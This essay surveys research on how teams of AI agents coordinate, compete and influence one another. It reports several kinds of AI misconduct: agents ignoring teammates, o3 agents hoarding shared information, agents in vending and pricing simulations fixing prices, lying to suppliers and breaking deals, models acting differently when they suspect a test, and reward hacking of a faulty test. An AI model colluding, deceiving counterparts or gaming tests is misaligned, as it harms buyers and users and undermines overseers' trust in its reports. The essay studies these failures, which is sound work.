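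The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps talking to each other. Their messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly increase success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build. Agents were fairly good at agreeing who would change which lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But two agents could divide the lines perfectly and still fail because they had never discussed what values their code should use.

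The researchers also examined 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as though it had not. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as an unanswered direct question.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an example of such a failure. One agent warned its partner not to add a section heading and the first agent's code to the partner's copy, because that would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the heading and the first agent's code. It had evidently taken in the details, since it repeated them, but not the request. Agents in the turf war overrode one another because they suspected sabotage, whereas this agent overrode a teammate that had clearly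 told it what to avoid.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Developers train models to be cautious about claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working on a separate copy of the code can't check what its partner says it has done, so it has to take some of it on trust. This hypothesis doesn't explain the broken promises.

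The problem persists in models newer than GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* tested Opus 4.8 on the clashing tasks described earlier and on cooperative tasks, where two agents had to build parts that would work together. A single agent succeeded in 86% of the cooperative tasks, and two agents unaware of each other in 57%. In just over half of the failures on these tasks, the two halves merged without conflict but didn't match on a name, the way to call a function or the form of some data. For instance, one agent's code might return a list when the other's expected a dictionary, a structure that looks up values by name.

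Agents succeeded more often when they took turns, with the second agent starting from the first one's finished code. Success on the clashing tasks rose from 16% to 54%, an increase too large to dismiss as chance. Success on the cooperative tasks rose to 77%, but with so few tasks, that increase could be due to chance. Taking turns used about as many tokens as working at the same time, but with 100 agents in a codebase, each might have to wait for 99 others.

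The size of the gap also depends on how the agents organise their work. *Relic* (2026) describes a way to organise agents as peers with no permanent leader, and reports a trial with Opus 4.6 on 47 of the Stanford tasks. A single agent completed 26 of them, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair using Relic's method 28. The difference between 26 and 28 means little, but pairs improved from 13 to 28 with the same model. So we shouldn't treat the poor results of ordinary pairs as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

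### Help that costs nothing

An agent may also fail its team by not helping when it could. The coding tests can't easily detect this, because an agent that ignores a question may be unhelpful or may just be busy with a difficult program. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a game simple enough to make these two cases easier to tell apart.

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks and needs four specific pieces to complete each one. A public list shows who holds what. Agents can request and send pieces without limit, and the sender keeps a copy, so it loses nothing by sharing. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. But an agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes itself, so sharing doesn't add to its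 own revenue.

The best strategy is for an agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can then finish its two tasks every two rounds, which makes 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks for the group. A simple program that followed this strategy completed 204, slightly more because the pieces gradually spread and agents had to ask for fewer of them.

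OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of that total, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to share. When a program answered all the requests, they still had to ask for the right pieces and hand in their work. The table shows tasks completed as a rounded percentage of perfect play.

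| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |

The o3 agents played almost perfectly once they no longer had to decide whether to share, so they clearly understood the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking for pieces and finishing tasks.

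The private reasoning of the o3 agents supports this reading. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold or bargain in 39.3% of it, and none in the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the agents had nothing to gain from one. When the researchers gave agents a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they shared, the o3 agents' output nearly tripled. Spelling out the best strategy in the instructions raised their output by 83%.

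The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In the normal game it answered about 95% of the requests it received, which suggests it wasn't hoarding information. It did badly only when the program requested every missing piece from everyone who held it, in every round. The o3-mini agents may have been unable to cope with so many messages.

The general claim that capability does not predict cooperation also needs some caution. It rests on eight models, which are too few to rule out a moderate relationship and are all now out of date. But it agrees with the game-building experiment, where Sonnet 5 shared more code than the stronger Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It also shows a gap in Anthropic's measures for that experiment, because an agent that ignored every question on the forum and finished its own files would have had an excellent record of merged pull requests.

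### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Opus 4.6 merged very little of its fantasy game but did far better on another large project. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. They produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux kernel for three processor families.

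The team had no leader and no forum. To avoid doing the same work twice, an agent claimed a task by putting a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that combined their changes, made the second one choose another. An agent that finished a task merged the others' latest changes into its own copy, sent back the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

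Other evidence suggests that such claims greatly reduce duplicated work. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) tested a system in which coding agents record their claims alongside the code. The share of completed work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and the number of different tasks completed per round more than tripled.

Claims are useful only when there are enough separate tasks to claim. The compiler's hundreds of failing tests provided enough, but the Linux kernel did not, so the agents overwrote one another's fixes there, and sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

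Carlini solved this by dividing the kernel's files between two compilers. GCC, an established compiler, built most of the files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler built the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, an agent could rebuild some of those files with GCC and try again. An agent could narrow 64 files down to one in six steps by halving the set each time. Each agent had a different selection of files, so it usually had a different bug to fix. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler built two particular files together, and these needed a further search.

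Carlini's new arrangement gave the agents less to disagree about, but did not make them any better at cooperating. The tests probably mattered at least as much, since they could check whether the compiler built programs correctly, while no test can measure whether a fantasy game is fun. The compiler team was also much smaller than the largest game swarms, and each agent merged its own work as it went. We can't say which of these differences mattered most without further experiments.

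Even with good tests, the agents' new features frequently broke old ones late in the project, so Carlini added automatic checks to catch such changes before they entered the shared version. The finished compiler still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it built were slower than those GCC built with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini was impressed by the result but uneasy about programmers releasing software that no person had checked.

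### Agent teams in the system cards

Anthropic's system cards contain more systematic comparisons between teams and single agents. For the Mythos 5 card, published in June, Anthropic tested teams of three, five and ten agents. Each team had a lead, but all the agents saw the full task, had the same tools and could message one another.

BrowseComp tests how well agents find obscure information on the web. A team of ten agents scored 4.2 percentage points higher than a single agent and was 2.7 times as fast. The comparison was reasonably fair, since each of the ten had a limit of one million tokens and the single agent had ten million. The best score, 93.3%, came from a different arrangement, in which a lead agent created long-lived subagents as needed.

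The team of five was 2.7 times as fast as one agent, but doubling it to ten saved no further time. On the easier questions, the team of ten typically took longer than a single agent, because coordination took more time than dividing the work saved. Most of the overall gain in speed came from a few very slow questions.

ProgramBench, the other test, is closer to the fantasy game. Agents receive a finished program and its documentation, but not its code, and have to write new code that behaves the same way. A team of five Mythos 5 agents finished 7.9 points above a single agent and took less than a third of the time to pass 60% of the hidden tests. But each agent here could use a million tokens, so the team had five times the single agent's allowance. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra tokens rather than teamwork.

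The results for Opus 5 in July were similar. Anthropic reports 93.6% on BrowseComp for a team of ten, 3.1 points better than the best single agent. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast as one agent, and a team of ten was 5.9 times as fast. On ProgramBench, a team of five reached the 60% mark 2.2 times as fast. The scores come from a version of Opus 5 that Anthropic did not release, so they are more useful for comparing teams with single agents than for judging the model. For both models, Anthropic calculated the speeds from the number of tokens and the time spent using tools, so customers would not necessarily see the same speedups.

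Teamwork helps some models more than others. *TeamBench* (2026) gave agents separate roles and compared them with a single agent on the same tasks. Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from working as a team, while Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test, gained only 2.2, and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. Separate roles seem to help most when a model can't plan the whole task alone. A model that can already do most of the task has less to gain, and each handover can introduce errors.

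The system cards report much more encouraging results than the Stanford tests, but their models were newer and their teams had an important advantage. Every agent in Anthropic's main team arrangement could read the whole task, while each Stanford agent knew about only one feature. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, pairs of Opus 4.8 agents succeeded in 83% of the cooperative tasks when each agent had the other's instructions and was told to solve both problems together, almost matching the single agent's 86%. One person setting the task for a whole team can easily supply this information, but two developers whose agents happen to meet in the same codebase would first have to find out about each other.

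## Agents that act alike: overloaded queues and fixed prices

In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment, 30 agents running the same model came online at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work within the shared codebase, named "mvp-game-loop". Programmers call the simplest working version of something an "MVP", short for minimum viable product, so the name was sensible, but it was a problem that so many agents chose it at once.

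### Why copies choose alike

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Two copies of a model with the same context assign the same probabilities. If "mvp-game-loop" has a 60% chance of being picked, about 18 of 30 agents will choose it without communicating. Thirty programmers would have different habits and probably come up with many more names.

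Anthropic found the same pattern in tasks with far more room for variety. In a writers' workshop where the agents had no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

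This uniformity may increase as models improve. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview behave more consistently than less capable Claude models across different prompts for the same situation. Users want a single assistant to be predictable, but in a large group, consistency makes it more likely that all the agents will make the same mistake.

Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of making a certain bad decision, and they decide independently. On average one of them makes it, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If ten copies of an AI agent have the same 10% chance but always choose alike, they also average one bad decision, but one time in ten they all make it. Real copies fall somewhere in between. A company that can absorb one bad decision but not ten is much safer with the people. Anthropic expects even the more varied agents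 in the wider world to act far more alike than humans would in the same situation.

Uniformity can also hurt the agents themselves, as it did when Anthropic had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over many rounds, players usually do best by cooperating, since defecting invites retaliation. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which wrecked their scores.

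This result is slightly odd because copies have an extra reason to cooperate. If your partner will do whatever you do, the only possible scores are 3 each if you cooperate and 1 each if you defect. Anthropic does not say whether the agents knew they were playing against copies, or in which round they defected. If they knew which round was the last, each may have realised that nobody could punish a defection in it.

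### The flooded job queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, they soon wrote background processes that polled the system up to 30 times a second to check whether it would take a job. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

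The agents had a reason to poll so fast. Suppose ten agents are waiting for one place, and the system gives it to a request picked at random. If each agent asks once a second, each has a 10% chance. An agent that asks 30 times a second makes 30 of the 39 requests, so its chance rises to 77%. Once the other nine do the same, each agent's chance is back to 10%, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. If one agent then went back to one request a second, its chance would fall to about 0.4%, so no agent has a reason to slow down alone.

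People do something similar when they keep refreshing a page to buy concert tickets, but some lose patience and most can't write a script to refresh it for them. Copies of a capable model can all write that script, and they are likely to do so at about the same time.

The figure of one in 20,500 may overstate how much work the flood held up. Most of the requests were presumably repeated attempts to submit the same jobs, and Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns. If that number was close to 117, the flood wasted a lot of computing but held up little work.

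*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a more careful experiment that measured the lost work. In it, 16 agents each had to finish one job before a deadline, and could choose between two simulated servers. One server could take six jobs a round and the other could take two. In one test, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all went back. This happened in all 12 groups. The agents could have finished in two rounds if they had split up, but two were still waiting after three. When the researchers hid the traffic figures, the agents finished sooner, because most of those rejected by the larger server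 tried it again.

In a later test, the larger server had failed and then recovered, and nine agents had one round left. The researchers showed them a record of a successful job on the recovered server. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose that server in all 24 trials where they also had a description of how it could recover. In each of these trials, six jobs finished, three missed the deadline, and the smaller server received no jobs. An agent that chose the smaller server would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-in-three chance at the larger one, so these agents, unlike those in the flooded queue, were not serving their own interests.

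All five models in the study left capacity unused when every agent had the same evidence. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number, with no instructions on how to use it. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread themselves across the servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. Overall, the agents chose each server about as often as before, but they no longer all chose the same one at once.

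### Would a mixture of models help?

Johnson (2026) found in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that diversity among models can make overload worse when a resource is scarce. He therefore seems to advise against using different models as a remedy when copies crowd together.

Johnson had seven agents repeatedly choose whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. An agent that tried won a point if the resource could serve all that tried, and lost a point if it couldn't. For an agent that held back, the points were reversed. Some groups contained several different models, and in some the agents adjusted their behaviour according to their results. The most sophisticated agents could also sense one another's behaviour and form factions, which Johnson calls tribes. For comparison, he calculated how a group of identical agents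 would do if each decided by flipping a weighted coin.

The coin-flippers overloaded the resource least when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents. Above that, groups of different models that learned from their results did best and almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give every car the same cheap software, but with five stations it should pay for diverse models that learn.

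This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's findings, because Johnson's coin-flippers are identical only in their odds. Each flips its own coin, so their choices are independent. The copies in Anthropic's experiments made similar choices at the same time. They are more like another of Johnson's groups, in which identical agents learned from the same results and could end up making the same choices together, and which did worst under scarcity.

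The coin-flippers also had an advantage unrelated to being identical, because Johnson set their coins to match the capacity. With one place for seven agents, each tried one time in seven. The agents in the other groups never learned the capacity. By a standard calculation, the coin-flippers would overload a single place in about 26% of rounds, whereas the agents with factions overloaded it in 91.5%. Much of that gap probably comes from how the coins were set, so it is weak evidence against mixing models.

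Johnson's work shows that different models won't necessarily make independent choices. His agents with factions usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus one loner. Three agents acting together will overload a resource with two places but fit easily into one with four. Whether a resource is overloaded depends on how many agents act together and how many it can serve. Counting the different models in use doesn't reveal how many agents will act together. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), by Mori and Johnson, uses a better measure based on what the agents do. It equals 1 if all their choices change together, and the number of agents if their choices are unrelated.

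The models in Johnson's main experiment were also tiny by current standards. The largest had 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They only predicted the next number in a list of recent demand, and could not write a polling script or negotiate. Johnson reports that in the experiment with Mori, which included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger models did worse than smaller ones, so capability alone evidently doesn't solve the problem.

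Johnson's coins and the numbers that Ezaki and colleagues handed out both suggest the easy remedy of giving each copy something different to act on. Computer networks have long done this by making devices wait a random time before retrying. This would not have been enough for Anthropic's job queue, because an agent could still gain by ignoring its delay and polling faster than the rest.

### The pricing game

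The agents' similarity mostly hurt them in the queue, but in a market it can help them at the buyers' expense. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, in which several sellers set prices for the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. If one seller charges more than the product costs, another can take all the customers by charging slightly less. Competition should therefore push the price down until it is barely above cost, even with only two sellers.

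Anthropic put three to eight agents in the game. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would cover which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Human managers who made such an agreement would break the law in most countries.

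The researchers then removed every direct channel. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers in perfect competition also charge the same price, close to cost, and Anthropic does not say how far above cost the matched prices were. Copies of one model might also arrive at the same price without looking at the board. Testing sellers with different costs or different models could help separate these explanations.

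Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple algorithms could learn to keep prices high, but only after long and costly training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in 2024 that agents built on GPT-4 needed no such training. The agents charged more than competitive prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. Anthropic's agents went further and made explicit agreements.

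### When a price floor holds

A seller in a cartel can make more money in the short run by breaking the agreement. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for a product, 90 buyers take the lowest price, and nobody will pay more than 20. If all three charge 20, each gets 30 buyers and makes a profit of 30 × 10 = 300 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 gets all 90 buyers and makes 90 × 9 = 810. If the other two respond by selling at cost from then on, the seller that broke the agreement makes no profit in later rounds.

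The choice depends on how much the seller values future profit. Let δ be the value of the next round's profit as a fraction of this round's. A seller that keeps to the agreement earns 300 + 300δ + 300δ² and so on, which adds up to 300/(1 − δ). This at least matches the 810 from cheating when δ is about 0.63 or more. δ can also be read as the chance that there will be another round. If that chance is 80%, keeping to the agreement is worth 1,500 on average, nearly twice as much as cheating. Under the agreement, buyers pay 900 more per round than they would at a price of 10.

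Cartels are harder to sustain with more members. With eight sellers, each earns 112.5 a round at the full price, while undercutting to 19 brings in 810, so the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.86. The agreement may also break down if everyone knows which round is the last. Cheating in that round can't be punished later, so each seller expects the others to cheat. Sellers then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

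None of this requires a private channel, because a public listings board lets the sellers notice a price cut quickly and respond to it. Removing the channel makes it harder to agree on a price in the first place, but copies of one model may still do so easily, since each is likely to pick the same price on its own.

The game is also a form of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which undercutting counts as defection. Anthropic's agents all defected in one version and all cooperated in the other. Their similarity explains why they all made the same choice within each version, but not why that choice differed between versions. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The wording may have caused it, since much business writing warns against price wars, while game theory textbooks often present defection as the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

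### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has seen agents collude in a much richer setting. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an agent starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible by running a vending machine for a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Futurism reports that in the solo version in February 2026, Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Claude World, it persuaded all three of its Arena competitors, including Gemini 3 Pro, to join a price-fixing cartel. It got a 40% discount from one supplier by falsely claiming to buy from nobody else. The cartel included another company's model, so agents don't have to be copies of one another to collude.

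Anthropic has partly explained such conduct. In the Opus 4.8 system card, it says that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. The company removed that training for Opus 4.8. According to the card, Andon Labs then found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct, but that result comes from the solo version, in which an agent has no competitors to collude with.

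Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that price-fixing became less frequent but did not disappear. The other kinds of deception the company had seen in recent Claude models were gone. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% anyway. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price, the same threat that sellers in the worked example use to hold one another to their agreement. When it refused to collude, it usually seemed to be avoiding punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

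The change in training made Opus 4.8 worse at business. Compared with Opus 4.7, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and paid honest ones roughly twice the price. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. A model can evidently combine business skill and honesty to some extent, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude and still beat both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the next Claude model that Andon Labs tested.

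Collusion increased again with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude. But in five Arena games with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization".

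In July, Andon Labs ran an Arena round with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents emailed one another under pseudonyms. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of what followed. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64. If every customer had bought from the cheapest machine, Sol's profit would have almost tripled until the others reacted.

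By September the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, once telling a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games without colluding, but it lied to suppliers too. A model that refuses to join a cartel may still be dishonest in other ways, so researchers have to test for each kind of misconduct separately.

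Many of these models seem to have known that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it might treat real people better. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 remembered details from the research paper about the benchmark, and assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy and a customer's complaint were part of the test. Results from a model that thinks it is being tested are weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

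### Project Deal

Anthropic has also tried a market with real goods, Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought, sold and haggled over employees' belongings on the employees' behalf. Sellers there had much less to gain from a common price floor than those in the pricing game and the Arena, because they were offering different things and every buyer had an agent that could bargain or walk away. In those two simulations, buyers could do little except choose a machine or a price.

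In the market, though, agents running a more capable model got better terms, and the people whose agents ran a weaker one didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Giving each side its own agent protects buyers from a cartel only if the agents are about equally skilled, or if people can tell when theirs is losing.

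## How agents influence one another: lies, false consensus and copied cheating

An agent that bargains for someone has to decide how much to believe of what the other side says. Agents on a team face the same decision when one of them reports something the others can't check. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in AI agents, explains that psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ability to judge how reliable other people are and what they want. Anthropic writes that language models have had little exposure to people who want to exploit them, since most applications only require them to follow a user's instructions.

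### Four scouts, one of them lying

In one of the August experiments, a Claude model, the listener, had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts rather than models. Each scout reported on part of this world, such as the speed of one route, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The researchers never told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

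The overlap made it possible to catch the liar. Suppose scout A reports that traffic on the north road moves at 60 km/h, and scout B reports 20. The listener can't tell which one is wrong. If scout C also reports 20, A is probably the liar, and the listener can disregard A's later reports, including those about roads that only A has seen.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One averages all the reports. In this example, it would put the north road at about 33 km/h and wrongly pick it over a south road where traffic moves at 30. The other excludes the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it.

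A scout that lies more often does more harm, but it is also caught sooner. Suppose the liar makes one report per decision, and two other scouts cover the same fact half the time. If it lies in 20% of its reports, the listener has a 10% chance of catching it at each decision, so catching it takes ten decisions on average, which is most of an episode. If it lies in 80%, the average is two and a half decisions. A vigilant listener should therefore cope fairly well with frequent lying, while a gullible one does steadily worse as lying becomes more frequent.

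Mythos 5 made the right choice about 85% of the time even as the lying increased, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. If every decision was between two routes, guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so the Sonnet models gained little from having three honest scouts. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

Real deceivers would be harder to catch than these scripts. One could be honest for months and lie only once, when a lot of money was at stake, so no earlier contradiction would give it away. Two liars that told the same false story would be worse, because a listener that excludes any source contradicted by two others would exclude an honest one. Copies of one model often make the same choices without any contact, so they might also confirm one another's honest mistakes.

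### The better candidate

A group can also choose the wrong option when all its members are honest. In what psychologists call a hidden-profile task, every member knows the facts that favour the wrong option, but the facts that favour the right one are divided among them.

Suppose four agents have to choose between two candidates for an engineering job, Novak and Ruiz, and every fact counts equally. All four agents know that Novak interviewed well, has a good degree and can start at once, and that Ruiz has a strong reference. Each agent also knows one fact in Ruiz's favour that the others don't. One knows that Ruiz has run a larger system, another that Ruiz has repaired a serious failure, the third that Ruiz has trained new staff, and the fourth that Ruiz has worked with the same clients before. Each agent prefers Novak because it knows three points for Novak and only two for Ruiz, even though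 all the facts together favour Ruiz by five to three.

All four agents prefer Ruiz only after three of them have shared their private facts. If one agent shares its fact, the other three see a tie, and the agent that spoke still prefers Novak. If two share theirs, those two see a tie and the other two prefer Ruiz. But if the agents begin by saying whom they prefer, they will find that they all agree on Novak, and they may see no reason to continue the discussion.

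Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind in hiring, investment and property buying. The agents discussed the options and voted, and an episode counted as a success if the better option won a majority. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models succeeded only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. If a majority meant at least three of the four votes, agents voting at random would have succeeded in about 31% of episodes, so groups running the other models did roughly as well as guessing, or worse.

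Anthropic writes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but most of the rise came in a single jump between Mythos 5 and the other models. Anthropic does not explain this jump.

People fail at these tasks in much the same way. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, while B and C had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. When each student read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, 18% of the groups chose A.

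The researchers had told the students that others in the group might have different information, but discussion didn't correct the mistake. In the version that steered everyone towards B, 61% of the students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Seven groups chose A despite the missing information, and each had at least two members who preferred A from the start. A 2012 analysis of many such experiments, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), confirmed that groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows.

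This is partly a matter of probability. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so they are more likely to leave out facts that count against it.

### Silence or disbelief

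A group can fail to use the facts scattered among its agents because agents don't mention them or because the others give them too little weight. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, separated these two causes. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases, while single agents with all the facts did so in 80.7%.

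On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent disclose everything it knew at the start. Success rose from 4% to 93% for groups running GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for groups running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents were evidently willing to believe one another's facts and able to use them once someone had mentioned them. Asking the agents to share everything worked less well than forcing them to. On three tasks, asking raised the success of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 47%, compared with 73% for single agents that had all the facts.

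Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. Adding agents to a team may therefore not make it more knowledgeable.

Groups succeeded far more often if, before voting, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. The researchers tested this on three models, and success rates rose from below 20% to between 73% and 80%. Simply ordering one agent to disagree was much less reliable. It doubled the success rate of GPT-4.1 groups but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%.

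These models are old, and Mythos 5 may need such a procedure less. The procedure also assumes that all the agents are honest. If one of the four agents wanted Novak to get the job, it could use its turn to invent a fact about Ruiz.

### Why no single level of trust works

An agent could protect itself from the lying scout by distrusting any source that no other source supports, but it would then also dismiss the one colleague who knew something important about Ruiz. A more trusting agent would listen to the colleague but also believe the scout. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting in general would fix one failure and worsen the other. The agents in the turf war were already suspicious, but they mistook harmless rivals for saboteurs.

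Agents can do somewhat better by distinguishing a report that others contradict from one that nobody else can confirm. Two other scouts saw something that contradicts the scout's lie, but nothing contradicts a private fact about Ruiz. This works until a liar learns to make only claims that nobody can check, and then the listener has to judge the source. If an agent gains as much from believing a true report as it loses from believing a false one, it should believe a teammate whose reports are true 95% of the time and ignore a stranger in a market where most such claims are false, and the same model may have to do both in one day.

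People have institutions to help with this, but agents have nothing comparable yet. A seller with a good reputation loses business by lying. Courts give less weight to witnesses who stand to gain from their testimony, and they protect lone witnesses. In peer review, an author's claims have to survive a critic. These institutions change what people gain by being honest or careful, and they catch some mistakes, but Anthropic points out that they don't make anyone a better judge of truth.

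Reputation may be the easiest of these to give agents. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) describes a way to train models to use their peers' earlier answers to decide whom to trust, and even fairly small models learned to do it. But their accuracy dropped sharply when they trusted the wrong peer. Reputation also deters only those who expect to be around later. An operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start a new one in seconds, so the record would have to follow the person or company behind the agent.

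### Cheating by example

Agents also learn from one another what they can get away with. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a paper on conformity in language models, cites a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955: people may follow others because they take others' answers as evidence of the right one, or because they feel pressure to go along. Agents may copy cheating for both of these reasons, or similar ones. Vaid (2026), at Harvard Business School, studied this copying in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

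Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. About four in five of the agents ran a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. For example, the task might be to add two numbers, with a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 5 when both numbers are 2. The instructions forbade this, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as written.

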